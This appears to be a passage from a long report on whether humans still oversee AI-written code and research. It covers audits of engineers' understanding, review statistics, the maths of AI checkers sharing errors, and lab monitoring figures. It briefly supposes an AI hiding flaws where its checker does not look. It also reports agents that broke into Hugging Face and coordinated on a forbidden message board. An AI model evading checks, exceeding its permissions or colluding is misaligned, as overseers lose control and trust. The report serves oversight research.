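| What they used the assistant for | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Answering a question or two, then writing all the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Debugging or checking their code, again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
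| Answering questions about concepts only | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Writing code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Writing code, then answering follow-up questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

Developers who repeatedly asked the assistant to check or fix their code learned least, which is discouraging for AI-assisted review. But the groups are very small, and the developers chose their own approach, so those who were struggling may have asked for more help. The last group is more encouraging. Its members had the assistant write the code, as the first group did, but then questioned it until they understood the result.

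The trial tested people learning something new, not experienced reviewers judging work in a field they know, and the quiz came right after the task. Shen and Tamkin expect, but did not test, a larger loss with coding agents, which work without waiting for a person to write a question.

### A minimum level of understanding

Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that oversight requires a minimum level of understanding, which they call the cognitive integrity threshold. In Bodkin and colleagues' summary, people understand less as automation increases, and below some critical level of understanding their oversight is empty even if they still approve everything. Lin and colleagues would regularly test people's understanding without AI help and have institutions step in when people fall below the threshold.

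A minimum level of understanding gives a company a target other than the number of approvals. But a threshold is useful only if someone can locate it, and understanding may not have one. A reviewer's chance of catching errors could decline steadily as their knowledge fades, with no point at which oversight suddenly stops being meaningful. The minimum would then be a policy choice, like a pass mark. To set it sensibly, researchers would have to compare how reviewers score on checks done without AI help with the share of deliberately planted errors they catch at work.

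Bodkin and colleagues object that Lin's framework does not specify how to apply the principle inside an AI company or what should happen when people fail. They propose the comprehension audit to address both.

### How a comprehension audit works

In a comprehension audit, independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research to find out whether they understand it. The auditors would ideally be outsiders who spend months inside the company and know the field as well as the company's specialists.

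The auditors begin by choosing a contribution, which is a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs. It might be a finished experiment, a new training dataset or a faster version of a system, and might include hundreds of code changes. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result must answer for all of it, however much of it AI did. The auditors choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or show signs of thin review. They then study the code, results and decision records without telling the team. They can drop a contribution they did not choose at random if they see little risk or good evidence of understanding, but they must write down why.

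The team learns of the audit only when the auditors schedule a meeting, at short notice so that nobody can cram. The meeting resembles the oral defence of a thesis and might last up to ninety minutes. Team members explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. They may use software, including AI, to find and display things, but not to analyse them or compose answers. They must say if they learned something only after finishing the work, because the audit tests what they understood at the time.

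The required depth depends on the subject.

| Tier | What it covers | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the code, how the team made its decisions | Thorough answers, including edge cases and failures |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | Good general knowledge and evidence of care |
| Limited | The inner workings of AI models and the root causes of their behaviour | No more than the field as a whole knows |

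The audit requires people to understand only what they built and decided. The bottom tier accounts for the fact that nobody fully understands what happens inside a large neural network.

A team passes if, for every question the auditors ask, at least one member can give an adequate answer. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for improvement, if a gap in its knowledge concerns a less important part or arose because a colleague left. A single critical gap is enough to fail. Bodkin and colleagues include two fictional cases, which Claude drafted and they edited. In one, a team describes the architecture well but fails when a follow-up question exposes what it doesn't know. In the other, a team that took a shortcut to meet a deadline passes because it understands exactly what it put off.

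After a failure, the company must pause all releases, including internal ones, of systems that depend on the work until the team shows that it has closed the gap. The pause continues during an appeal. A unit that fails repeatedly loses the right to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. Individuals face no penalty, because fear for their jobs would give them more reason to bluff.

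Other industries already examine people as well as products. For example, regulators license nuclear plant operators. But engineers understand the principles behind those plants, while the proposal deals with work that may be new to everyone involved. No AI company has tried the proposal yet.

### How many audits are enough

The auditors cannot examine everything, so they have to infer from a sample whether understanding is failing across the company. Suppose a share *f* of all contributions would fail an audit, and the auditors choose *n* at random. As with repeated reliability tests, all of them pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ if the results are independent, so the probability *P* of finding at least one failure is

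P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Rearranging gives (1 − f)ⁿ = 1 − P, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f).

If a quarter of contributions would fail, auditors need 17 audits for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because n = ln 0.01 / ln 0.75 = −4.605 / −0.288, which is just over 16. If one in twenty would fail, they need 90, because n = −4.605 / −0.0513, or about 89.8.

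| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The rule is good at ruling out widespread failure. If 17 random audits all produce passes, the company can be fairly sure that fewer than a quarter of its contributions would fail. But the company can't tell from a single failure whether it has a small problem or a large one, because 17 audits would find at least one failure 58% of the time even if only 5% of contributions would fail.

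The formula also assumes that the audit never passes a team that doesn't understand its work. If a quarter of teams lacked understanding but the examination exposed only 60% of them, each audit would have a 15% chance of finding a failure, and the auditors would need 29 audits for a 99% chance of finding at least one. Nobody knows the real detection rate. The auditors could improve their odds by concentrating on contributions that look risky, but those audits would no longer show how common failure is across the company.

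### The price of an audit

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial run of 22 audits would take two full-time auditors about three months, at roughly two audits a week. It would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's staff time, or around 45 and 7 hours per audit. Ninety audits would take the same two auditors almost a year. A large AI company could afford more auditors, but few people have the expertise.

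The estimate omits the larger burden, which is the extra time staff would need to understand their work well enough to pass. If they needed no extra time, the audits would have little purpose. If understanding an item took an hour, the prospect of an audit would push an engineer who now approves 400 items a week back towards 40, which would slow development. Bodkin and colleagues expect some of the benefit to come from the prospect of an audit alone, citing a 1996 study in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation.

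### Rehearsed answers

Teams with a release at stake will have a reason to pass a check without understanding, and Shen and Tamkin's early trial runs show how hard it is to enforce a check done without AI. In the first run, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter instructions. The researchers solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform, where they could record participants' screens.

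A live examination has advantages over an online quiz, because follow-up questions are hard to prepare for and the auditor can see whether someone is reading from a screen. But it is much harder to establish what a person knew months ago than what they know now. An engineer who studied the work the night before may sound just like one who always understood it, and one who understood it at the time may have forgotten the details since. Auditors can look for decision records from the time, but AI may have written those too.

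Cramming after an approval has some value, since the company ends up with somebody who understands the system. But the original approval was still uninformed, and the cramming hides how many other approvals were like it.

### Explaining a change and catching its flaw

The audit's central assumption is that people who can explain their work are better at noticing what is wrong with it. This is plausible, and there is some evidence for it so far. The judges in the RLHF experiment were fooled more often by programs whose logic they could not follow. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the developers who had learned less about the library were also worse at finding errors in code that used it. But neither experiment tested whether the people who could best explain a piece of work caught more of its flaws.

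An engineer can also understand the code but misjudge what it is for. For example, they could describe the file-permission change perfectly, including the ten-minute delay, without realising that a hospital customer needs to cut off a dismissed employee at once. The grading rules allow for this by treating errors of scientific judgment as matters for advice, not as failures of comprehension, so a team that fully understands a badly designed experiment can pass.

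An auditor could end the meeting by showing the team a version of its own code with a serious fault added, then compare how often strong and weak explainers found it. Bodkin and colleagues do not include this in their trial, which would mainly measure cost, scheduling and whether two auditors agree on grades. They acknowledge that if the trial found no gaps in understanding, they could not tell whether the staff had none or the test was too weak to reveal them. Examining a few people on work they had no part in would help, because if they could pass, the test would clearly be too easy.

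### What a team knows together

Modern AI systems are too large for one person to know in detail, so the audit lets a team divide the questions among its members. This is a sensible concession, but the team can miss problems that take two members' knowledge to see. For example, one engineer may know that the service remembers permissions for ten minutes, and another may know that administrators rely on removing access instantly. Together they know enough to see the problem, but neither will see it unless they discuss it.

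An audit that asked each of them about their own part would miss this. Questions about new cases would be more likely to reveal it, because predicting what happens when an administrator removes access requires both facts. The deep tier covers how components work together, so auditors have reason to ask such questions. They might also note whether the team answers at once or works out the answer in the meeting, since in the second case nobody knew it when they approved the change.

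Collective knowledge also disappears when people leave. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that when an expert on an important system leaves, someone else should have about two months to learn their work before further changes have to stop.

### Tracing the defects that got through

Besides auditing what people know, a company can examine what they missed. Chan and colleagues (2026) propose oversight effectiveness retrospectives, in which a company determines how much human and automated review each discovered defect received. It would also track the number of defects and how long they took to surface, separately for minor and serious ones.

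Suppose a customer reports that a fired employee could still open files, and the company checks its records. If the assistant flagged the delay and the engineer dismissed the warning, either the engineer's judgment was poor or the assistant raises too many false alarms. If the assistant said nothing and the engineer never opened the code, the six-minute review depended entirely on the assistant. If the engineer read the right lines and saw nothing wrong, more reading time might not have helped.

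Retrospectives use real errors, so they avoid the artificiality of seeded ones, and reviewers cannot pass them by rehearsing. But they come late and cover only the defects somebody has found. If a company's reviewers and customers both overlook a type of fault, its retrospectives will show no faults of that type. Bodkin and colleagues add that Chan's team sets no level at which the results should make a company slow its use of automation.

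Chan and colleagues also suggest oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI to sabotage the company's research and checks whether the oversight systems catch it. This reveals faults before they do harm, but as described it mainly tests the automated part of oversight, not the people.

Companies could use retrospectives to check the audits by comparing how many serious defects later turn up in work from teams that passed easily and from teams that barely passed. If the numbers were about the same, being able to explain a piece of work would be weak evidence of how well somebody had reviewed it.

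## What happened to human review as AI-written code multiplied

No AI company has tried comprehension audits, but software firms already record every code change, who approved it and what reviewers wrote about it. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can comment on before someone merges it. Because developers adopted AI early and heavily, these records are the largest body of evidence on what reviewers do when the work multiplies. They are good evidence of who reviewed a change and how long the review took, but much weaker evidence of whether the reviewer would have noticed a fault.

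### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for two AI coding tools and did not limit their use. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

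In April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. With strict controls for company-wide trends, the researchers estimate that AI use accounts for about a 1.46-fold increase. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and other statistical methods gave smaller estimates.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share that received an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

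Shares alone don't show how much reviewing people did, so the table applies them to the growth in volume, with 310 pull requests at the end for every 100 at the start. The results are rough because the share and volume data may start in slightly different months.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
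| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| AI review (overlaps with the rows above) | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more, but most of the increase came from approvals without a comment, which almost tripled. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month. A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so comments are an imperfect measure of real review. But if they are even a fair measure, oversight capacity grew by about two thirds while apparent throughput tripled.

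A queue did form during 2025. For changes that a person commented on, the 90th-percentile completion time rose from about 63 hours to a peak of about 114, and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The same measure for all changes peaked near 66 hours and then fell, because a growing share skipped careful human review. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. He and his colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by letting changes bypass human review rather than by reviewing faster. For the changes that nobody read, AI had replaced the human reviewer, so this was no longer strictly AI-assisted evaluation.

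### What a steady revert rate can mean

The company's simplest measures of quality barely moved. The share of pull requests that eventually merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. The researchers also checked whether AI-written changes needed repair soon after merging. Developers whose merged change was AI-written were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week than developers whose change was not. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they may just have been busier.

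Someone who accepts tested reliability in place of understanding can take this as good news. People stopped reading roughly a third of the changes, and the company did not undo more of its work. If the missing reviews had been stopping many serious faults, some should have surfaced quickly. Either the AI reviewers were catching those faults, or the human reviews had not been catching many.

A sceptic can answer that the merge rate depends on how strict the reviewers are, and the company had changed its reviewers. Automatic approval merges a flawed change as readily as a sound one. A revert happens only when somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and chooses to undo it. A permission check that lets a dismissed employee keep opening files may go unnoticed for a year. By then other code depends on it, and the team will probably repair it instead of reverting it.

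The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, against 1.8 times for all pull requests and 1.4 times for reverts. They could not see the company's list of known issues, so they cannot tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. The company's labelling of AI-written changes may also be biased toward safer ones. The researchers claim only to have evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and say they cannot rule out slower declines.

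That summary is fair, but it doesn't settle which of the two readings is right. Full reviews of a random sample of the unread changes would help, because they would show what the AI reviewers miss.

### Slower review at 655 firms

One company with a public target and unlimited AI tools is not typical. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a working paper by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, studies a much larger group using data from Jellyfish, a platform that engineering organisations use to monitor their own activity. The November 14 version, as described in Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms and 445 million recorded events from January 2021 to August 2026. The firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare them before and after adoption. The paper has not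 yet been peer reviewed.

After firms adopted coding agents, they produced 44% more lines of code and 35.7% more pull requests. Completed tasks in Jira, a system for tracking work, rose by 13.7%, an increase that Woodruff says the economists call borderline. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that an earlier version of the study, with data up to March 2026, found no statistically significant increase in completed software. The newer estimate suggests that completed work grew, but much less than code did.

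Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer. In the earlier version, the average time from submission to merging had risen from 7.03 to 10.48 days, and UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that the share of pull requests on which reviewers required changes had nearly doubled. Chen and Stratton also estimate that firms cut coding labour by 22.7% and increased review labour by 43.4%.

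Woodruff, who writes a newsletter about software, had argued two days earlier that most teams turn review into a rubber stamp. After reading the paper, he withdrew the claim. He now thinks pull requests grew more than finished work because reviewers caught bad code and sent it back. The doubling in required changes supports him, and bug reports per developer did not change significantly. But agents may also write more code for the same task, which would produce a similar gap however carefully people reviewed it. Bug reports also miss outages, and in one of the economists' 21 interviews, an engineer blamed AI-written code for outages at their company.

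The evidence that people are reading more closely depends more on time than on comments. In the earlier version, comments per pull request rose by 35%, and AI agents left 23.3% of all review comments. If the 35% includes the agents' comments, and agents had left almost none before, human comments per pull request rose by only about 4% (1.35 × 0.767 ≈ 1.04).

According to Woodruff, reviewers already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews at these firms. Hiring therefore can't expand review capacity quickly, because new engineers need time to learn the system.

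These firms may differ from the company in He's study because AI wrote less of their code. In March 2026, AI agents accounted for 10.8% of their pull requests, according to UA.News. At He's company, about 90% carried a label attributing them to AI, although the label probably covers more kinds of AI help. Firms that pay for engineering analytics may also be more disciplined than most, as Woodruff points out. If careful review survives mainly where the volume is still manageable, these firms could follow He's company as their volume grows. Nobody has tracked enough firms for long enough to know whether that will happen.

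Chen and Stratton simulated the next five years and found that if review continues at its present pace, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises 341.4%. Woodruff worries that managers will see the second figure and speed up review by approving more changes automatically. Time to approval would fall whether they did that or made real review faster through better tests and smaller changes.

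AI review tools have not yet made the volume manageable. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which surveyed 2,590 people, found that 82% had used AI to review code, and four fifths of those used it at least half the time. It also tested whether using AI for review was linked to how much difficulty people had with volume, and the results did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty. This doesn't show that AI review fails to help, since interviews suggested that people may turn to it because they have too much to read.

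### From code written to software released

Review is one of the stages between writing code and releasing software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured several of these stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, between 2022 and 2026. They combined public activity with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tool. They matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active person in the same calendar week a year earlier, because many people who appeared not to use AI in the year of adoption might have been using it privately.

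Developers who adopted AI autocomplete made 40% more commits (saved sets of changes). Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The number of projects people worked on rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%. The drop is even steeper when measured from lines of code, which rose by 741% with agents that work alongside the developer, while pull requests rose by 65% and releases by 20%. The study has no estimate of releases for agents that work alone, which can't release software directly, as Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity*.

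Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with new human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two are needed in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, so more of one is useless without more of the other. At a high value, plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. Their estimate is 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

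A simplified version with one stage shows how strong that limit is. Let *X* be the amount of code arriving, *H* the human effort at the next stage and *Y* the finished output. With an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weights, the standard formula is

Y = (½ X⁻³ + ½ H⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If *X* and *H* both start at 1, *Y* is 1. Ten times as much code with the same human effort raises output to (0.0005 + 0.5)^(−1/3), or about 1.26, and adding even more code cannot raise it past that. Doubling the human effort as well raises output to about 2.51. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the example shows why a firm with plenty of AI-written code gains little from more code and a great deal from more human effort, or from needing less human effort.

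Human effort in this model includes testing, launching and deciding what to build, so the estimate does not measure how carefully anyone reviews. Releasing more software also does not always mean more useful software. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new applications but no increase in total use during the first three months after launch, so customers may be part of the bottleneck.

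### Comments on open-source AI projects

The code most relevant to overseeing AI development is the code used to build AI. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues analyzed leading open-source AI projects, whose review comments are public, up to June 2026. They found that the projects produced more code and that people wrote fewer review comments per line. People wrote far fewer comments per line on code from automated accounts that run fleets of agents.

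A fall in comments per line is only limited evidence that reviewers were less attentive. At He's company, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. A reviewer who left two comments on a pull request of each size would have gone from 5.7 comments per hundred lines to 3.3 while giving each change the same attention. An average over all lines also gives the most weight to the accounts that submit the most code, so a few fleet accounts could lower it while review of everyone else's work stayed the same. The low rate for the fleet accounts is harder to explain away, though people may have commented little on their code because automated tests had already checked it or because it was repetitive.

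### What laboratory staff say about their own work

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic predicted that if its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". He's company reached that bottleneck in 2025 and eased it by letting more changes through without a human reading them. The prediction therefore holds only if a company keeps requiring human review.

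The evidence that some staff have already lost track of their work is testimony. The Anthropic employee quoted earlier, who has days of not knowing what they have been up to, appears in the same report. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who barely looks at raw code, says his colleagues are becoming less able and less willing to take real responsibility for research that the models drive, and increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world".

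Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has published a list of the steps organisations go through as they adopt AI. He places Anthropic on step 3, where people step in only when something looks wrong, and says it is "pushing toward 4". At step 4, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once and other agents start most of them. Bodkin and colleagues, who quote him, object that neither step includes a check that anyone understands the work.

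These people know their own habits well, so Selsam's account of what he reads deserves more weight than his account of what his colleagues can still do. A few striking remarks can't show how common the experience is, and Bodkin and colleagues chose them to support a proposal. The speakers also work for companies that sell AI systems, so the claim that an engineer no longer needs to read code promotes their employers' products as well as serving as a warning.

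The companies publish some figures about their research, including how often people have to intervene in an agent's work. Bodkin and colleagues consider this the closest available measure of understanding, but not a good one. It counts an engineer who sends an agent back because a test failed the same as one who read the code and saw that the test was wrong.

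## Whether an AI checker shares the errors of the system it checks

When people stop reading some of the code, as they did at the software company that doubled its output, the AI reviewer is often the last check on it. The reviewer adds little protection if it misses the same faults as the coding agent. Researchers can test this part of the circularity objection by counting how often the two fail on the same items.

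### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose a coding agent rereads its own changes and misses 20% of the flaws in them. A separate assistant, tested on the same flaws, also misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Otherwise the answer depends on the correlation between their misses, written ρ, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when the two always miss the same flaws. If each misses a share *m*, the share that both miss is

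m² + ρ × m(1 − m).

If an AI system and its checker each miss a share m of the flaws, and their misses have correlation ρ, then both miss a share m² + ρm(1 − m). If their errors were independent, both would miss m², and shared blind spots can add at most m(1 − m) to that. With m = 0.2, both miss 4% of the flaws at ρ = 0, 12% at ρ = 0.5 and 20% at ρ = 1.

The assistant can only catch flaws that the agent left in, and it misses 0.2 + 0.8ρ of those, or 60% when ρ is 0.5. So an assistant that flags 80% of the flaws in a general test would flag only 40% of those in the agent's work. In the earlier example of six-minute reviews, that lowers the share of flaws the engineer and assistant catch together from 77% to 41%.

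A company might respond by adding more AI checkers. The correlation between pairs does not determine how three or four checkers behave together, so the table uses a simple model. For a share ρ of flaws, either every checker catches the flaw or every checker misses it, and on the rest they err independently. The share of flaws that *n* checkers all miss is ρm + (1 − ρ)mⁿ, where m is the share that a single checker misses.

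| Checkers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.6% | 12% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.7% | 10.4% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 2.1% | 10.1% | 20% |

At ρ = 0.5, adding checkers never brings the chance that all of them miss a flaw below 10%. A less pessimistic model, in which flaws range smoothly from easy to hard, gives 12%, 8.8% and 7.0% for two, three and four checkers. Even the four-checker figure is far above the 0.16% that four independent checkers would achieve.

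A mediocre reviewer whose errors are independent can help more than several good reviewers who share the same errors. At ρ = 0.5, a person who misses half of all flaws, independently of the AI checkers, would cut the share of flaws missed from 12% to 6%, a larger improvement than adding two more AI checkers under either model. The person has to check the work before reading the assistant's report, because people often accept a wrong verdict once they have seen it.

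### How alike the mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one covering 71 models and the other 349. In the 71-model collection, each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. In the 349-model collection, the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

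Comparing the models with random choice can overstate how much they have in common, because exam writers include wrong options that tempt people, and two unrelated models might choose the same one. The reason hardly matters for oversight, since an assistant that makes the same mistake will approve the wrong answer. The 60% leaves out how often both models are wrong at the same time, so it is not ρ.

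Choosing a checker from another company does not guarantee different errors. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, a model from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in the smaller collection, and gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of those cases. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

More accurate models also agreed more often. In the smaller collection, the regression predicts 60% agreement between two average models from different companies and 62% between two from the same company. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, it predicts about 74%. In the larger collection, sharing a company added 6.6 points and higher accuracy added about 5.

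Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that comes closer to ρ. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their errors were unrelated:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of questions and pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%, for a total agreement of about 65%. If they actually agree on 83%, κ is (0.83 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.51. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so an uncertain answer counts differently from a confident one. κ equals ρ when two equally accurate models make yes-or-no judgments and each answer is treated as certain.

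Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both question sets. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger in models tuned to follow instructions.

Two checkers can catch more flaws in total even as their errors become more similar, because better models also make fewer mistakes. If *m* falls from 20% to 10% while ρ rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the share of flaws that both miss falls from 8.8% to 6.4%. But the second checker becomes less useful, because it catches 36% of the flaws the first one misses, down from 56%. A company that relies on the second checker to justify six-minute reviews would get less protection from it even as its tools improved.

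Both papers are from 2025 and cover models well behind today's, and nearly all their evidence comes from questions with a fixed list of answers. A code change has no such list, and an assistant can overlook a flaw without making the same mistake itself. Models from the same company also don't always make the same errors. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also built CriticGPT, which found serious problems in answers that a person had rated flawless.

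These studies also measure only unintentional errors. If a system deliberately put its flaws where the assistant doesn't check, the effective ρ for those flaws would be close to 1, even if it had been low in tests.

### Judges and models like themselves

An AI checker that shares a system's errors will overrate that system's work. Goel and colleagues tested this with nine judge models and 39 models under evaluation. Each evaluated model answered 8,707 hard questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Each judge then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

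AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and similarity. For example, a large Qwen model from Alibaba judged a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model from Meta right 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

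Part of the 0.84 correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it receives arises because good models resemble good judges. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine judges. They have not shown that similarity causes the higher marks. Showing that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

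Kim and colleagues found the same favouritism with a simpler kind of judge, which answered each question itself and marked another model right if the answers matched. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. A weak assistant checking a stronger system would therefore reject good work, and engineers who keep seeing false alarms may stop reading them. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against known answers before relying on its error rates.

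Differences between models also help in training. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned larger models on labels written by smaller ones, across 180 training runs, and the larger model gained more on tasks where the two had differed more at the start. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, while the smaller models scored 79.2%. This supports the optimists, since it shows that a less capable overseer with different knowledge can improve a system. If models' mistakes become more alike, such overseers will have less to teach.

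### Testing an assistant on known flaws

A company can measure ρ, the correlation between the two systems' misses, without trusting either system if it has a list of flaws that people have confirmed. If the list has 200 flaws and the coding agent and the assistant each miss 40, they would have about 8 misses in common if their misses were unrelated. If they instead have 24 in common, they miss the same 12% of the flaws, and ρ is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.5.

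Building the list of known errors is the hard part, as *FindTheFlaws*, a collection by Recchia and colleagues, shows. For graduate-level science questions, GPT-4 drafted solutions that argued for a wrong answer, and experts, most of them with PhDs, then changed 165 of the 198 drafts. The researchers asked for errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with a calculator and web search. They also asked for a clear first wrong step, so they could check whether an assistant had found it.

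For medicine, the researchers used GPT-4's own mistakes instead of planted ones. They chose 319 exam questions, about 80% of which GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and had two clinicians assess each answer without seeing the exam's answer key. The clinicians reported a median of 29 minutes per question, or very roughly 300 hours in total. On 97 questions neither clinician chose the official answer, so the researchers set those aside as unreliable. Natural errors take a lot of expert time to confirm, experts may disagree about the hardest ones, and no list of them can include errors that both experts and models miss.

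The programming questions directly show a blind spot in GPT-4. GPT-4 inserted a subtle bug into working code, and test cases confirmed that the code now failed. A fresh copy of GPT-4 was then asked whether the code worked. The researchers kept 325 programs whose bugs the fresh copy missed, so ρ between author and checker is 1 on this set by design. Human programmers correctly judged 98.4% of the programs in a set that mixed these with working ones. A different checker helps most with flaws like these, which were hard for GPT-4 but not for human programmers.

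The collection also tests whether a model can identify the error in a flawed solution. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as two newer models at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but much worse at identifying the error. Annotators found faults in GPT-4's argument for the correct verdict in half of the 648 programming problems.

Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the planted flaws may not resemble those of a model trying to deceive, and that the models they tested already matched or beat their human baselines on most of the datasets. A single clinician recognised only 44% of GPT-4's wrong medical answers as wrong, and almost all the models did better. They also used a Claude model to decide whether each answer named the same error as the experts, and two of the models under test were Claude models. They warn that this grader may favour certain styles of explanation,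 and Goel's results suggest that it might also favour related models. Having people regrade a sample would measure any such bias.

### Claude's ratings of Claude's work

Anthropic faced a version of this problem in September 2026, when it published a figure for how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the measure, which Anthropic calls a prototype R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL4, "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5.

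The company used its own models to make the ratings from internal records, including Slack messages. "Leading" is hard to count independently, and some of the records may be Claude's own descriptions of its work. If Claude tends to describe its contribution too generously, another copy of Claude may accept the description. The bias could also be in the opposite direction.

A constant bias would affect both months, so it would distort the 26% more than the rise from below 1%. The rise would be less reliable if a newer model rated August more generously than an older one rated February. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's view that other laboratories could reproduce the index with third-party validation. Mint's account gives no figure for how often Claude's ratings matched human ratings.

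Such a comparison would take little effort. If people rated 400 randomly chosen pieces of work without seeing Claude's ratings, they could estimate the true share to within about four percentage points. Ratings from another company's model would be a weaker check, because Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

Mint also reports that Anthropic uses a monitor to check every action its agents take before it happens. In August, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reviews the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people.

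People therefore see about one flagged transcript in 2,000, and which one they see depends on automated review. If the systems at each stage have similar blind spots, a worrying transcript could get past all of them. Reading even 50 random transcripts a week, in addition to the escalated ones, would begin to show how often that happens.

### How METR read the agents' records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated on a message board they weren't supposed to have. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts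 of the agents' reasoning and actions.

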